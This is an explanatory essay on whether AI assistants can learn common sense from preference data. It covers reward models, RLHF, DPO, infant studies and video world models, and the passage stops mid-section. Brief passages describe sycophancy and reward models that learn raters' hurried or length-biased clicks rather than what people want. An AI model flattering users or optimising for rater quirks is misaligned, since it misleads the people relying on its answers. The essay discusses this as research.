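# Whether AI can learn common sense from human preference data

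## The question, and how preference training works

Common sense is the everyday understanding of objects, people, norms and intentions that most adults apply without formal teaching. Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on preference data, records of which of two or more answers a person (or a model standing in for one) judged better. Researchers disagree about whether a system can acquire common sense from this data. Sceptics hold that common sense is innate to humans, that it does not generalise from small datasets, and that training meant to align a model with human wishes does not affect it. Their opponents hold that enough human feedback could give a model common sense.

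A question that spread across social media in February 2026 has become a common test case. The user says "I want to wash my car", adds that the car wash is 50 metres away, and asks "Should I walk or drive?" The right answer is to drive, because the car must be there. *The Model Says Walk* (2026), by Li, Zhang and colleagues, reports that all four assistants in the original post recommended walking. Some researchers, including Jo in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), put the car wash 100 metres away, which doesn't change the right answer.

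### What common sense consists of

Common sense has at least four parts. Physical common sense concerns objects and places, such as knowing that a glass breaks when it falls on tiles, or that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. Social common sense concerns what other people feel, want and are likely to do. Normative common sense concerns what behaviour is acceptable, such as knowing that it's rude to phone a stranger at three in the morning. The fourth part is understanding what a speaker means, such as recognising that "Can you pass the salt?" is a request and not a question about ability. The car-wash question requires physical common sense and a little of the fourth part, because the user wants a clean car, not advice on the healthiest way to travel 50 metres.

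Definitions of common sense differ in how much they treat it as a store of facts or as a skill. *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence* (Choi, 2022) describes it as an ability to reason intuitively about everyday situations, drawing on rich background knowledge of the physical and social world. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (Brachman and Levesque, 2021) emphasizes the effective use of everyday knowledge to reach practical goals. Under this second definition, a system could hold every relevant fact and still lack common sense if it couldn't use those facts effectively.

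The social psychologist Martin Bauer (2024), in *AI with Common Sense*, distinguishes eight concepts of common sense. One is self-evident knowledge that people everywhere share, and Bauer places most AI research under this concept. Another is a community's sense of how its members should behave, which the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico took to be partly universal and partly a product of local history. The difference matters when collecting human judgements, because raters from any country will agree that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, but may well disagree about when it is rude to arrive late.

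Common sense also requires three separate things: knowing the relevant fact, applying it (noticing that it matters here), and acting on it (letting it decide the answer). A model knows the fact if it answers yes when a user asks whether a car must be present for its own wash. The same model may fail to apply that fact when asked whether to walk or drive to the car wash and told only the distance, or it may mention the fact and still recommend walking. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) scores applying and acting separately on the car-wash question. Under one set of instructions, seven of twenty replies identified the need for the car and six recommended driving, but only two did both.

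When a model fails to act on a fact it knows, it is easy to conclude that it doesn't know the fact. One cause of such failures is sycophancy, in which a model goes along with what a user says or wants when it has grounds to object. Correct answers can also mislead, as Li and colleagues point out. A model might say "drive" because it took into account that the car has to be at the car wash, or because it usually gives that answer to walk-or-drive questions. To tell which, they change one fact. If the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, the sensible answer becomes "walk", and a model that still says "drive" was never applying the fact about where the car has to be.

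### An old problem

AI researchers were already working on almost the same example in the 1950s. At a conference in Teddington, England, in December 1958, John McCarthy presented a design for the Advice Taker, a program that would reason from sentences in formal logic. McCarthy (1960) wrote in *Programs with Common Sense* that a program has common sense if it automatically deduces a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences from what it is told and what it already knows. In the paper's example, a man is sitting at his desk at home, where his car is too, and wants to be at the airport. The program has to conclude that he should walk to the car and then drive, using premises such as "home is walkable", "the county is drivable" and a rule that he can drive only when he is at the car.

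McCarthy expected nearly all of these premises to be in the memory of any machine that could find its way around as well as a person. The paper only sketches how the program would retrieve the right few, by looking up facts filed under the goal. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel attacked this point from the audience. In *Discussion of the Paper*, he said the "decisive question" was how a machine with countless millions of stored facts would pick out the ones it needed. In the terms used above, Bar-Hillel was asking how a machine would apply knowledge that McCarthy assumed it had.

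Later projects put most of their effort into building the store of common-sense knowledge itself. Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to write down, in a logical language, what everybody takes for granted. By 2002 it had taken about $60 million and 600 person-years of work, and by 2017 it held about 24.5 million rules and assertions, largely written by hand. Open Mind Common Sense, which ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 1999 to 2016, instead collected over a million plain English statements from more than 15,000 public volunteers, such as "A coat is used for keeping warm".

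Choi thinks hand-built logical rules have repeatedly proved too narrow and brittle because new situations keep arising that no rule covers. Choi's own group took a middle path with COMET, a language model trained on 1.3 million written commonsense statements. None of those statements described a person stacking kindling and logs and dropping some matches, but when given that sentence, COMET inferred that the person might want to start a fire. The model had generalized beyond its training examples, which a list of statements cannot do, and current assistants generalize much further.

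### From predicting text to comparing answers

Developers build an assistant in stages, and it could learn common sense at any of them. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sequence.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. Developers start with a network whose parameters are random and train it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a vast collection of documents. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Training lowers the loss, which here is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did follow. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Such collections include stories, manuals and forum posts about people driving to car washes, so a model can pick up a great deal of everyday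 knowledge before anyone rates its answers. The resulting model, called the base model, is good at continuing a text but unreliable at following instructions.

Everything after that is post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which people (or a stronger model) write good answers to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them, with the same loss as before. For the car-wash question, someone would write a reply that recommends taking the car and explains why. Such demonstrations are expensive, and they show the model only good answers.

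Preference data are cheaper to collect. A rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the prompt asks how to write to a professor about a late assignment. The preferred answer apologises and offers a new deadline, while the rejected one advises saying that you were busy and that professors have to deal with it. That pair plainly contains some normative common sense, but it doesn't include the rater's reason. Some companies have let raters express how strongly they prefer an answer, on scales of up to eight points, but almost everyone reduces the result to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, according to Nathan Lambert in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*. The record is the same whether a rater picks "drive" because the car has to be there or because the answer was shorter.

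### The Bradley–Terry formula and a worked example

The next step turns comparisons into scores. A reward model is a model trained on preference data to give any answer a number that predicts what people will prefer. The link between scores and choices comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

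P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both doesn't change the probability. For each pair, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice.

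Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to an answer that recommends driving to the car wash and 0.5 to one that recommends walking. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is 0.82, so the model predicts that about 82 in 100 raters would choose "drive". If a rater chooses "drive", the loss is −ln(0.82), or 0.20. Training then widens the gap between the scores slightly, in proportion to the prediction error, 1 − 0.82 = 0.18.

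Suppose the "walk" answer is friendlier. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reproduces a real reply of this kind, in which a chatbot praises the question, gives numbered reasons for walking and allows for driving only if the user has trouble walking. A rater in a hurry picks the "walk" answer. The reward model had given that choice a probability of only 0.18, so the loss is 1.70, and training pushes the score of "walk" up and the score of "drive" down with a force of 0.82. At these scores, one careless judgement pushes about four and a half times as hard as one careful judgement in the other direction.

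Over many ratings, the reward model's predicted probability for each answer settles at the share of raters who choose it. If 60 per cent choose "drive", its score ends up ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, above that of "walk". If only 40 per cent do, "walk" leads by the same margin. The formula has no term for whether the car gets washed, so the reward model can predict its raters perfectly and still score the wrong answer higher if most of them let tone or length outweigh the mistake.

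### From scores to behaviour

A reward model only grades. To change what the assistant writes, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): the assistant produces answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from the model it was before this stage. With β for the strength of the penalty, the ideal outcome has a simple form:

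new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score/β).

The result depends heavily on the old probability. Suppose the assistant originally recommended driving 10 per cent of the time and walking 90 per cent, with the same scores of 2.0 and 0.5. With β = 1, the odds of "drive" rise by a factor of about 4.5, which brings its probability to 33 per cent. Halving β brings it to 69 per cent. RLHF thus reweights answers that the model could already produce. Under the exact formula, an answer with zero probability stays at zero, but real training only approximates the formula, and what the model learns on one prompt affects its answers to others.

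Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. The formula above turns scores into changes in probability, so DPO works backwards and uses the change in an answer's probability as its score. The developers put these scores into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the assistant on the pairs directly. This is simpler and needs less memory, but the assistant no longer generates fresh answers for grading during training. Zeng and colleagues illustrate the risk with three possible answers to one prompt. In the data, the first answer is preferred to the second, and the third, which the original model never gave, does not appear. DPO can reach its lowest possible loss while shifting much of the probability to that third answer. They conclude that DPO generalises poorly when the pairs cover few of the possible answers. Everyday life offers so many situations and possible replies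 that the pairs are bound to cover only a small share of them.

Another kind of post-training uses verifiable rewards instead of human judgements. A verifiable reward is a signal from an automatic check of correctness, such as a software test or a comparison with a mathematics problem's known solution. One reproduction of the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 gave 2 points for a final answer that matched the solution, −1.5 for a mismatch and −2 if the program could find no answer to check. The method has been fundamental to training powerful reasoning models. Used on its own, it produced a version of DeepSeek-R1 that mixed languages in its replies, so the developers added fine-tuning and preference training afterwards. Practical advice usually has no such check. Someone could register "drive" as the correct answer to the car-wash question, but would then have to enter an answer for every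 other question too, similar to the manual work that Cyc's developers did for several decades.

### Three sceptical claims and the opposing view

People often state the sceptical view as one thesis, but it contains three claims about quite different matters.

The innateness claim is about human beings. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, quoted by Bauer, wrote of principles that "the constitution of our nature leads us to believe". The modern counterpart is the core knowledge hypothesis that infants are born with a few systems for representing objects, number, places and other agents. A sceptic adds that ratings of chatbot answers cannot replace what humans inherit through evolution.

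The small-data claim is about learning. Even a large set of comparisons covers only a tiny part of the situations that people handle without effort, and a model may learn something much narrower than the rater had in mind. From the car-wash pair, it might learn to say "drive" whenever a car wash comes up, even to someone who only wants to buy a gift card there. Adding another pair to fix that error would still leave other errors uncorrected.

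The alignment claim is about what post-training changes. Lambert notes that a reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length into a single number, along with the rater's culture and the way the comparison was framed. If raters respond mostly to the manner of an answer, training an assistant on their choices improves its manner but leaves its understanding of cars and car washes as it was after pretraining.

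There are good arguments for the opposing view. Judging is far easier than writing, which is Lambert's reason for collecting preference data. People cannot list everything they take for granted, as the long effort to build Cyc showed, but they recognise a silly answer when they see one, so a comparison captures common sense that the rater could not have put into words. If pretraining has already supplied the facts, feedback only has to teach the model which ones matter and that they should determine the answer, a much smaller task than teaching the facts. A reward model also scores answers that no person has rated, so each judgement generalises beyond the answers the rater compared. On this view, an error like the car-wash one is a sign of too little or careless feedback, and more and better comparisons would remove it. COMET gives some support to the claim about generalisation, but it learned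 from written statements, so it leaves open whether choices between answers would have worked as well.

Each sceptical claim could be true while the other two are false. Common sense might be innate in humans and still learnable by a machine, even from modest amounts of data, just as foals stand within hours of birth and engineers can still train robots to walk. The small-data claim could be true even if children learn all their common sense from experience and preference training can supply it, as long as that training requires millions of comparisons. The alignment claim could be true even if common sense is easy to learn, because the pairs that companies collect might reward other qualities.

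The alignment claim could also be true without supporting the sceptic's conclusion. Post-training might add no common sense because pretraining has already supplied it, in which case the assistant would still have common sense. Testing a finished assistant cannot distinguish this possibility from the sceptical one. To tell them apart, researchers have to compare the same model before and after preference training, and check each time whether it knows the relevant fact, applies it and acts on it.

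## Is common sense innate? Evidence from infants and from models that learn from video

Most of the evidence that common sense is innate comes from experiments with babies. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke makes the fullest case in *What Babies Know* (2022), which argues that humans are born with six systems of core knowledge, covering objects, places, numbers, geometric forms, agents and social partners. Spelke thinks these systems evolved long before humans did, that each covers a narrow domain, and that children later combine them, largely with the help of language. The system for objects represents things as solid bodies that move along unbroken paths and continue to exist when out of sight.

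Other animals seem to share some of this knowledge. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of primates, marine mammals, crows and chicks. Chicks are especially useful because a researcher can control everything they see from the moment they hatch, which isn't possible with babies.

### What longer looking means

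Babies can't say what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a flat screen that swung back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge. They repeated this until the babies lost interest and looked away sooner, a process called habituation. Then they put a box behind the screen, where the rising screen would hide it. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, the screen completed the half circle because the experimenters had secretly moved the box.

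The babies looked longer at the impossible event, even though it showed the full swing they had already seen many times. If they simply preferred something new, they should have looked longer at the short swing. The experimenters concluded that the babies knew the box was still there and expected it to block the screen. Psychologists call this method violation of expectation and have used it to study gravity, support, number and other topics.

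Critics argue that babies look longer at the full swing simply because it contains more movement, and babies like to watch things move. In 1999 Susan Rivera and colleagues left out the habituation phase and found that babies looked longer at the full swing even with no box in the way. Garrido and colleagues point out that habituation reduces such preferences to some degree, and the case for core knowledge doesn't depend on one experiment. Babies a few months old also look longer when a box barely resting on its support fails to fall. Researchers still need to check each result for a simpler explanation, and five-month-olds could have learned this knowledge after birth.

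### Do babies prefer helpers?

Small samples are another weakness of infant research, and the best-known example is a study of social common sense. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a puppet, the Climber, failing to get up a steep hill. A Helper pushed it up the hill and a Hinderer pushed it down. The babies could then reach for either the Helper or the Hinderer, and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the Helper. Babies also chose the Helper over a neutral character, and the neutral character over the Hinderer. The experimenters took this as evidence that humans have an innate ability to judge others by how they treat third parties.

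*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012) proposed that babies had merely associated the characters with striking movements. The Climber bounced after reaching the top, and babies might like whichever character appears alongside the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested this by comparing the effect of the bouncing with that of a social cue, whether the Climber looked towards its goal, and concluded that the gaze drove the babies' choices.

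Neither side of that exchange had established that most babies have the preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 infants reached for the Helper, exactly the number expected by chance. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports a much larger attempt by ManyBabies, a consortium that runs the same experiment in many laboratories. Its researchers registered their plan in advance, tested 1,018 babies aged 5.5 to 10.5 months in 37 laboratories on five continents, and included 567 of them in the analysis. Among those who saw the Climber, 49.34 per cent chose the Helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed a lifeless object up or down, 55.85 per cent chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50 per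 cent.

The analysis in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* leaves out almost half of the babies tested, which shows how hard it is to get clean data from this age group. But the sample is still about twenty times as large as in the first 2007 experiment, so a preference as strong as the original would have been obvious, though a weaker one may exist. In July 2026, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reported that 11-month-olds did favour helpers in a different scene, involving a ball, when the researchers measured looking instead of reaching. Babies may also understand helping without preferring those who help. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) concludes that they treat help as a sign that one character cares about another.

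The failed replication therefore weakens the case for an innate moral sense much more than the case for innate knowledge of objects. The case for innateness is even weaker for another part of common sense, understanding what a speaker means. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observes that toddlers are often too literal, which suggests that people learn this skill. A two-year-old who picks up the phone and hears "Is Mummy there?" may say "yes" and put it down again. This is an everyday observation, not an experiment, and an ability that appears late isn't necessarily learned, since adult teeth also appear late. But children practise conversation for years and improve throughout.

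Much of what adults call common sense also concerns things too recent to have shaped human evolution. Core knowledge might include the idea that a car stays where it is until something moves it, but people have to learn the rest from experience, including what a car wash is.

### Learning about objects from video

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, drew on this research in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) to argue that AI systems need more built-in structure, including ways to represent objects, places and causes, and that learning from data without it won't be enough. Marcus and Baillargeon later helped create InfLevel, a set of test videos based on infant experiments, and the AI systems of the time did poorly on it.

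In 2022, Luis Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind published a model that gave Marcus's view some support. They trained it to predict what would happen next in computer animations of simple shapes rolling, falling and colliding. The researchers had already divided each frame into separate objects, so they built in the idea of an object but no rules for how objects behave. After as little as 28 hours of video, the model's prediction errors were larger for impossible events, such as one object passing through another, than for possible ones. A similar model without the division into objects did much worse.

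Garrido and colleagues, at Meta, removed that help. Their model, V-JEPA, learns from ordinary video with parts of the picture masked and no objects labelled. One network, the encoder, turns the video into a representation, a long list of numbers that summarises its content. Another, the predictor, estimates the representation of the masked parts from the visible ones. Training reduces the difference between this estimate and the actual representation of those parts.

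To test V-JEPA, the researchers let it process the first frames of a new video and predict the representation of the frames that follow. They call the prediction error "surprise":

surprise = | predicted representation − actual representation |.

Each test item pairs two matching videos, one possible and one impossible, and V-JEPA is right if its prediction error is larger for the impossible one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on IntPhys, which uses simple computer-generated scenes, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel. Untrained copies of the network scored close to chance, and so did a model that predicts pixels instead of representations. On a further set of IntPhys videos, V-JEPA did at least as well as people on every property tested.

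The model needed surprisingly little variety in its training video. Its largest training set holds about 15 years of video, mostly tutorials on things like cooking, but a version trained on only 128 hours of it still scored above 70 per cent on each property tested in IntPhys. By comparison, a five-month-old who is awake for ten hours a day has had around 1,500 hours of experience. This makes the model's learning look more efficient than it was, because the researchers kept the total amount of training fixed at the equivalent of 30 years of video, so the 128-hour version went through the same material about 2,000 times.

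Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can come to understand intuitive physics without hardwired core knowledge. Their results support this for some properties, such as objects continuing to exist when hidden, but trained models did not do significantly better than untrained ones on solidity and collisions. Solidity was one of the two things the drawbridge experiment tested, so V-JEPA was weakest on something that babies appear to grasp at five months.

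### A harder test, and doubts about surprise

IntPhys turned out to be too easy. Its successor, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), has realistic scenery and moving cameras, and it hides objects for longer. Every scene comes in four versions. In one example, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by bricks, and it either keeps going straight or changes direction. The only physically possible versions are those where the ball goes straight on the clear path or changes direction on the blocked one. A model that rates the same movement as more surprising regardless of the path will be right only half the time.

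People judged 96.4 per cent of the main videos correctly, based on a majority vote of three viewers per video. V-JEPA fell from 98.3 per cent on the old test to 53.8 per cent on the new one. Its successor, V-JEPA 2, scored highest among the models at 57.5 per cent, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered in words, scored 55.6 per cent. Poor memory may explain part of the drop. V-JEPA models process only three or four seconds of video at a time, while these videos last about ten, and a model cannot detect that an object has disappeared if it has no record of the object.

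Another possibility is that the models hold more physical knowledge than the surprise measure reveals. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) tested this by training simple classifiers to identify impossible videos using the internal states of several video models. The classifiers scored between roughly 55 and 68 per cent, so the models do hold some hidden knowledge, though far less than people have.

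The surprise measure has problems similar to those of looking times. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) showed V-JEPA 2 a ball falling towards either a solid platform, where it should stop, or a gap, where it should keep falling. In both settings, V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped. This looked like detection of the impossible event over the gap, but on the platform the error was higher for the normal event than for a ball passing through solid matter. The error depended on the kind of movement, and critics say the same of babies' looking times in the drawbridge experiment.

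A model that matches people's scores may still reach its answers differently. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used Physion, a test in which the viewer sees the start of a scene and predicts whether two objects will touch. A classifier trained on top of V-JEPA 2 with about 8,000 examples was right 73.2 per cent of the time, against 74.2 per cent for people. Yet its answers differed from the human majority on 26.4 per cent of the scenes, while two random halves of the human group differed on only 4.8 per cent. The model did better with linked objects and worse with rolling objects and falling dominoes, where one event leads to another. An assistant with this kind of knowledge could score well on average and still make mistakes that no person would make.

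### Video from children's own heads

The kind of video might matter more than the amount. Tutorials are filmed by adults for adults, whereas babies look closely at the same few rooms, toys and faces for months. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50 per cent on IntPhys 2, no better than chance. V-JEPA 2, a larger model trained on over 1.7 million hours of video, more than 3,600 times as much, scored only 52 per cent in the same comparison.

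Aw, Kotar and colleagues at Stanford had more success with a different design. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026), they trained a model on 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children. The model receives one complete frame and at most a tenth of another, taken a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest. It can copy what things look like from the first frame, so the visible patches of the second mainly show how things have moved. This pushes the model to separate objects' appearance from their motion.

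The Stanford model scored close to 100 per cent on most parts of a short physics test, in which a hand pushes, lifts or pulls away objects. A version that learned from 132 hours of a single child's recordings did about as well. V-JEPA 2's design, trained on the same children's videos, did worse. The test is much easier than IntPhys 2, though. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the true later frame than the starting frame is. The model never has to remember a hidden object, so the test doesn't measure object permanence.

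Aw and colleagues use their result to separate two meanings of "innate". A creature might be born with knowledge, such as the fact that objects are solid, or with machinery that learns such facts quickly. Their model has innate machinery, since its designers chose how it learns and how to read answers out of it, but it learns about objects from experience. They argue that a compact learning program would fit into a genome more easily than a store of facts. If human babies work in a similar way, evolution would have given them a head start, as Spelke claims, but less of it would consist of knowledge than she thinks.

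### Models that answer in words

Everyday AI assistants learn mostly from text, but many are multimodal, meaning they can also take images or video. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested 230 such models, released up to early 2025, on 1,503 questions covering twelve abilities, from object permanence to tool use. In one type of question, someone hides a ball under a cup and shuffles the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is. People averaged 87 per cent and the best model, OpenAI's o1, averaged 75. The gap varied greatly between abilities, as these percentages of correct answers show.

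| Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 88 | 53 | 57 |
| Intuitive physics | 92 | 59 | 75 |
| Seeing what another person sees | 92 | 43 | 55 |
| Understanding intentions | 82 | 85 | 88 |
| Using tools | 92 | 97 | 98 |

The models did worst on abilities that children develop early and matched or beat people on some that develop late. Larger models did much better than small ones on the late abilities, but size helped significantly less on most of the early ones, and larger models did worse at seeing what another person sees. To test whether correct answers came from understanding, the researchers altered 45 questions to reverse the right answer, as the gift-card version does for the car-wash question. Several models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered ones.

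One result suggests that the models already had some of the knowledge they seemed to lack. Accuracy rose by more than 6 percentage points when the prompt included a short description of the concept behind the question, while promises of a tip and instructions to think step by step did little. A description of object permanence doesn't reveal which cup the ball is under, so it can only help a model that already has some grasp of the idea but failed to apply it.

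Newer models are much better. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) used pairs of almost identical pictures with opposite outcomes, such as a box resting just short of the tipping point at a table's edge and the same box just past it. A model solves a pair only if it gets both outcomes right, which would happen 25 per cent of the time by guessing. Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved 87.3 per cent of the pairs based on real scenes when it answered in words, and 93.3 per cent when it could first write code to measure the picture.

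Eleven models that answer by generating a video did far worse. The best solved 31.3 per cent of the real-scene pairs, and none got above 5.3 per cent on the simulated ones, mostly because they produced the same outcome for both pictures. Telling them the right outcome in advance raised the best model's average over both kinds of scene from 18.3 to 73.7 per cent. So the models could often generate a video of a box falling when told that it would fall, but could not tell this from the picture. Learning to predict video had taught them what events look like, but not reliably what causes one event rather than another.

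### From an innate head start to a limit on machines

Even if humans are born with core knowledge, machines might still learn it. Natural selection produced any innate knowledge by keeping whatever worked over many generations, and training is a different search process that might arrive at the same knowledge. In tests on simple scenes, V-JEPA had learned that hidden objects persist, though nobody had built that in. This is a direct counterexample to the strongest version of the sceptical argument, which holds that such knowledge must be built in.

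A weaker version of the claim is still plausible. If evolution gives babies some of their common sense, a machine that starts without it may need much more data than a baby, or a different kind of data. The results on IntPhys 2 favour the second possibility, since thousands of times more video hardly helped. Su and colleagues suspect that children learn by moving, acting and seeing the effects, which a head camera only partly records. Text may be another source of common sense. Gemini 4 Argon's success on the Flip Test shows that a model trained on language and images can predict many everyday physical outcomes, though the test, unlike IntPhys 2, doesn't require it to remember hidden objects.

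V-JEPA and the Stanford model learned by predicting masked patches of video, with a detailed correction for each patch, rather than from human preferences. Their successes are evidence against the claim that common sense must be innate, but not evidence that human ratings could have taught the same thing. If anything, they suggest that a model can learn much of its physical common sense before any rater is involved, as a chatbot's base model may do from text.

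Testing Gemini 4 Argon can't settle the matter either, because a test of the finished model doesn't show which stage of training produced the ability. Preference data is most promising for failures that a short description of the concept could fix, where a model has some of the knowledge but doesn't apply it. If raters keep choosing answers that take the hidden ball into account, a model might learn to do so without a reminder. Whether it would learn to apply the concept generally, or only to balls and cups, depends on how much a choice between two answers can convey.

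## Arguments and theorems about what comparisons can teach

Some arguments against learning common sense from preferences are about what a choice between two answers can convey, and don't depend on how any particular model performs. Researchers have formalized some of these arguments as theorems.

### Why add similar examples?

In the TED talk *Why AI is incredibly smart and shockingly stupid*, Choi (2023) described three questions that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, got wrong. When asked how long thirty clothes would take to dry in the sun if five take five hours, GPT-4 answered thirty hours. When asked how to measure six litres with a six-litre jug and a twelve-litre jug, it gave pouring steps that left the six-litre jug empty. It also answered that cycling over a bridge suspended above nails and broken glass would very likely cause a flat tyre.

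Choi expected optimists to propose fixing such mistakes by adding similar examples to the training data, and asked why that should be necessary. People answer these questions correctly without practising on similar ones, and children learn basic common sense without reading a trillion words. If a model needs new examples after each failure, it is learning something different from what people learn, even if every fix works. Choi compared this approach to trying to reach the Moon by making the tallest building one inch taller at a time.

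The later history of the clothes question, which Choi recounted in Quanta Magazine's *Will AI Ever Have Common Sense?* (2024), fits this argument. The question became popular, and ChatGPT soon began to answer it correctly. Choi then reordered the clauses, and GPT-4 got that version wrong for another month or two before answering it correctly. In a third version, a shirt takes three hours to dry and a pair of trousers takes five, and ChatGPT went back to multiplying. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed, so added examples may not explain the fixes. But we would expect this pattern if each correction teaches a narrow rule. A rule such as "repeat the number of hours in the question" works for the first version but not for the third, which contains two such numbers.

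People may rely on similar examples more than Choi's argument suggests, since any adult who answers the clothes question has seen laundry dry many times. After the talk, TED's Chris Anderson asked how a child gains common sense, if not through more input and some human feedback. Choi replied that children also form hypotheses, test them by interacting with the world, and work out general concepts from the results. RLHF is a little closer to this than pretraining, because the model tries answers and gets a reaction. But the reaction comes from a person who reads the answer and doesn't test it on real clothes.

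Choi's own research also complicates the sceptical case. Choi thinks models miss some common sense because people find it too obvious to write down. Networks such as COMET learn from written statements of this knowledge, and Choi reports that they "can really generalize fast", which is evidence against the broadest form of the small-data claim. Choi also grants that GPT-4 had acquired a lot of common sense, though it was much more brittle than a person's. Choi told Anderson that nobody yet knew whether scale alone would be enough.

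### How much one choice can convey

One reason written rules might work better than corrections is that they contain more information. "Clothes that hang in the sun together dry at the same time" states the rule. If a rater prefers "five hours" to "thirty hours" as the drying time, the choice fits that rule but also fits "repeat the number of hours in the question", "pick the smaller number" and "never multiply".

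A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information. A million choices therefore carry at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, about the size of 20,000 words of plain text. This is far less than the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. A model that had to learn all its common sense from raters' choices would be very unlikely to succeed.

But selecting something the model already has takes very few bits. Suppose pretraining has given a model a million candidate rules for answering practical questions, and one of them is right. If each comparison eliminates half of the remaining candidates, twenty comparisons are enough to find it, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. Real comparisons are far less efficient, because raters make mistakes and most pairs eliminate few candidates. The clothes pair, for example, leaves at least four. Still, preference data could plausibly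 be enough to select the right rule if pretraining has already supplied the common sense.

### Having common sense and using it

In the comments on an essay by John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, Wentworth and Rohin Shah debated whether that would happen. Wentworth argues in the essay that it is hard to specify what a person wants in a form that an AI could use. People's preferences change when they drink, grow older or hear a new argument, and no physical signal records them cleanly. If an AI treats everything typed on a keyboard as its user's wishes, it will also act on what a cat types by walking across the keys.

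Shah thought that a common-sense understanding of people would handle most of these problems, without a formal theory of human values. AI systems would acquire this understanding because it helps with prediction. If someone says "they gave me a million packets of hot sauce", a system that takes the sentence literally will do badly at predicting how many packets are in the bag. The same goes for much of what people say, so training a system to predict well should teach it common sense whether or not its developers intend this.

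Wentworth doubted that this would cover the right parts of common sense. The parts that are useful for almost any goal might not be enough to handle human values, which might also require parts that are useful for little else. For example, anyone can tell that a string of random symbols probably didn't come from a person. But an AI whose goal is to act on keyboard input could know this and still act on symbols typed by a cat walking across the keys.

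Shah replied that such a system has common sense but isn't motivated to use it when it interprets instructions. The two then discussed how training could produce that motivation, or, in the terms used earlier, how a model comes to apply and act on what it knows.

Shah suggested a method close to RLHF, in which the system learns to choose the action that people approve of most for each instruction. Shah thought it plausible that a system would most naturally do this by predicting what a real person would think of each action. Wentworth objected that the most accurate predictor would model the whole process that produced the approval data, including the person at the keyboard. It would predict what the person types, even when that differs from what the person wants. With preference data, it would predict which answer a rater clicks. The Bradley–Terry formula supports Wentworth's objection,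 because it fits the reward model to raters' clicks, including hurried ones.

Shah agreed that the most accurate predictor would simulate the rater and the room in detail, but didn't expect training to produce it, because such a simulation is very complicated and predicting what the person wants is much easier. Shah presented this as a forecast about future systems and accepted that it might be wrong for extremely powerful ones. Wentworth agreed.

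Shah's argument works well for haphazard mistakes. A reward model can't easily predict that a particular rater will misread a particular question, so such errors mostly average out. The argument is weaker when mistakes follow a simple pattern. If raters tend to choose longer answers, a reward model can predict their choices better by favoring length, and it can learn to do so easily because that rule is much simpler than any account of what people want.

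### Post-training as an election

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) proved in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that training on comparisons can leave a model far from the best it could be, even if developers can request any comparisons they like, in unlimited numbers, and all of them are correct.

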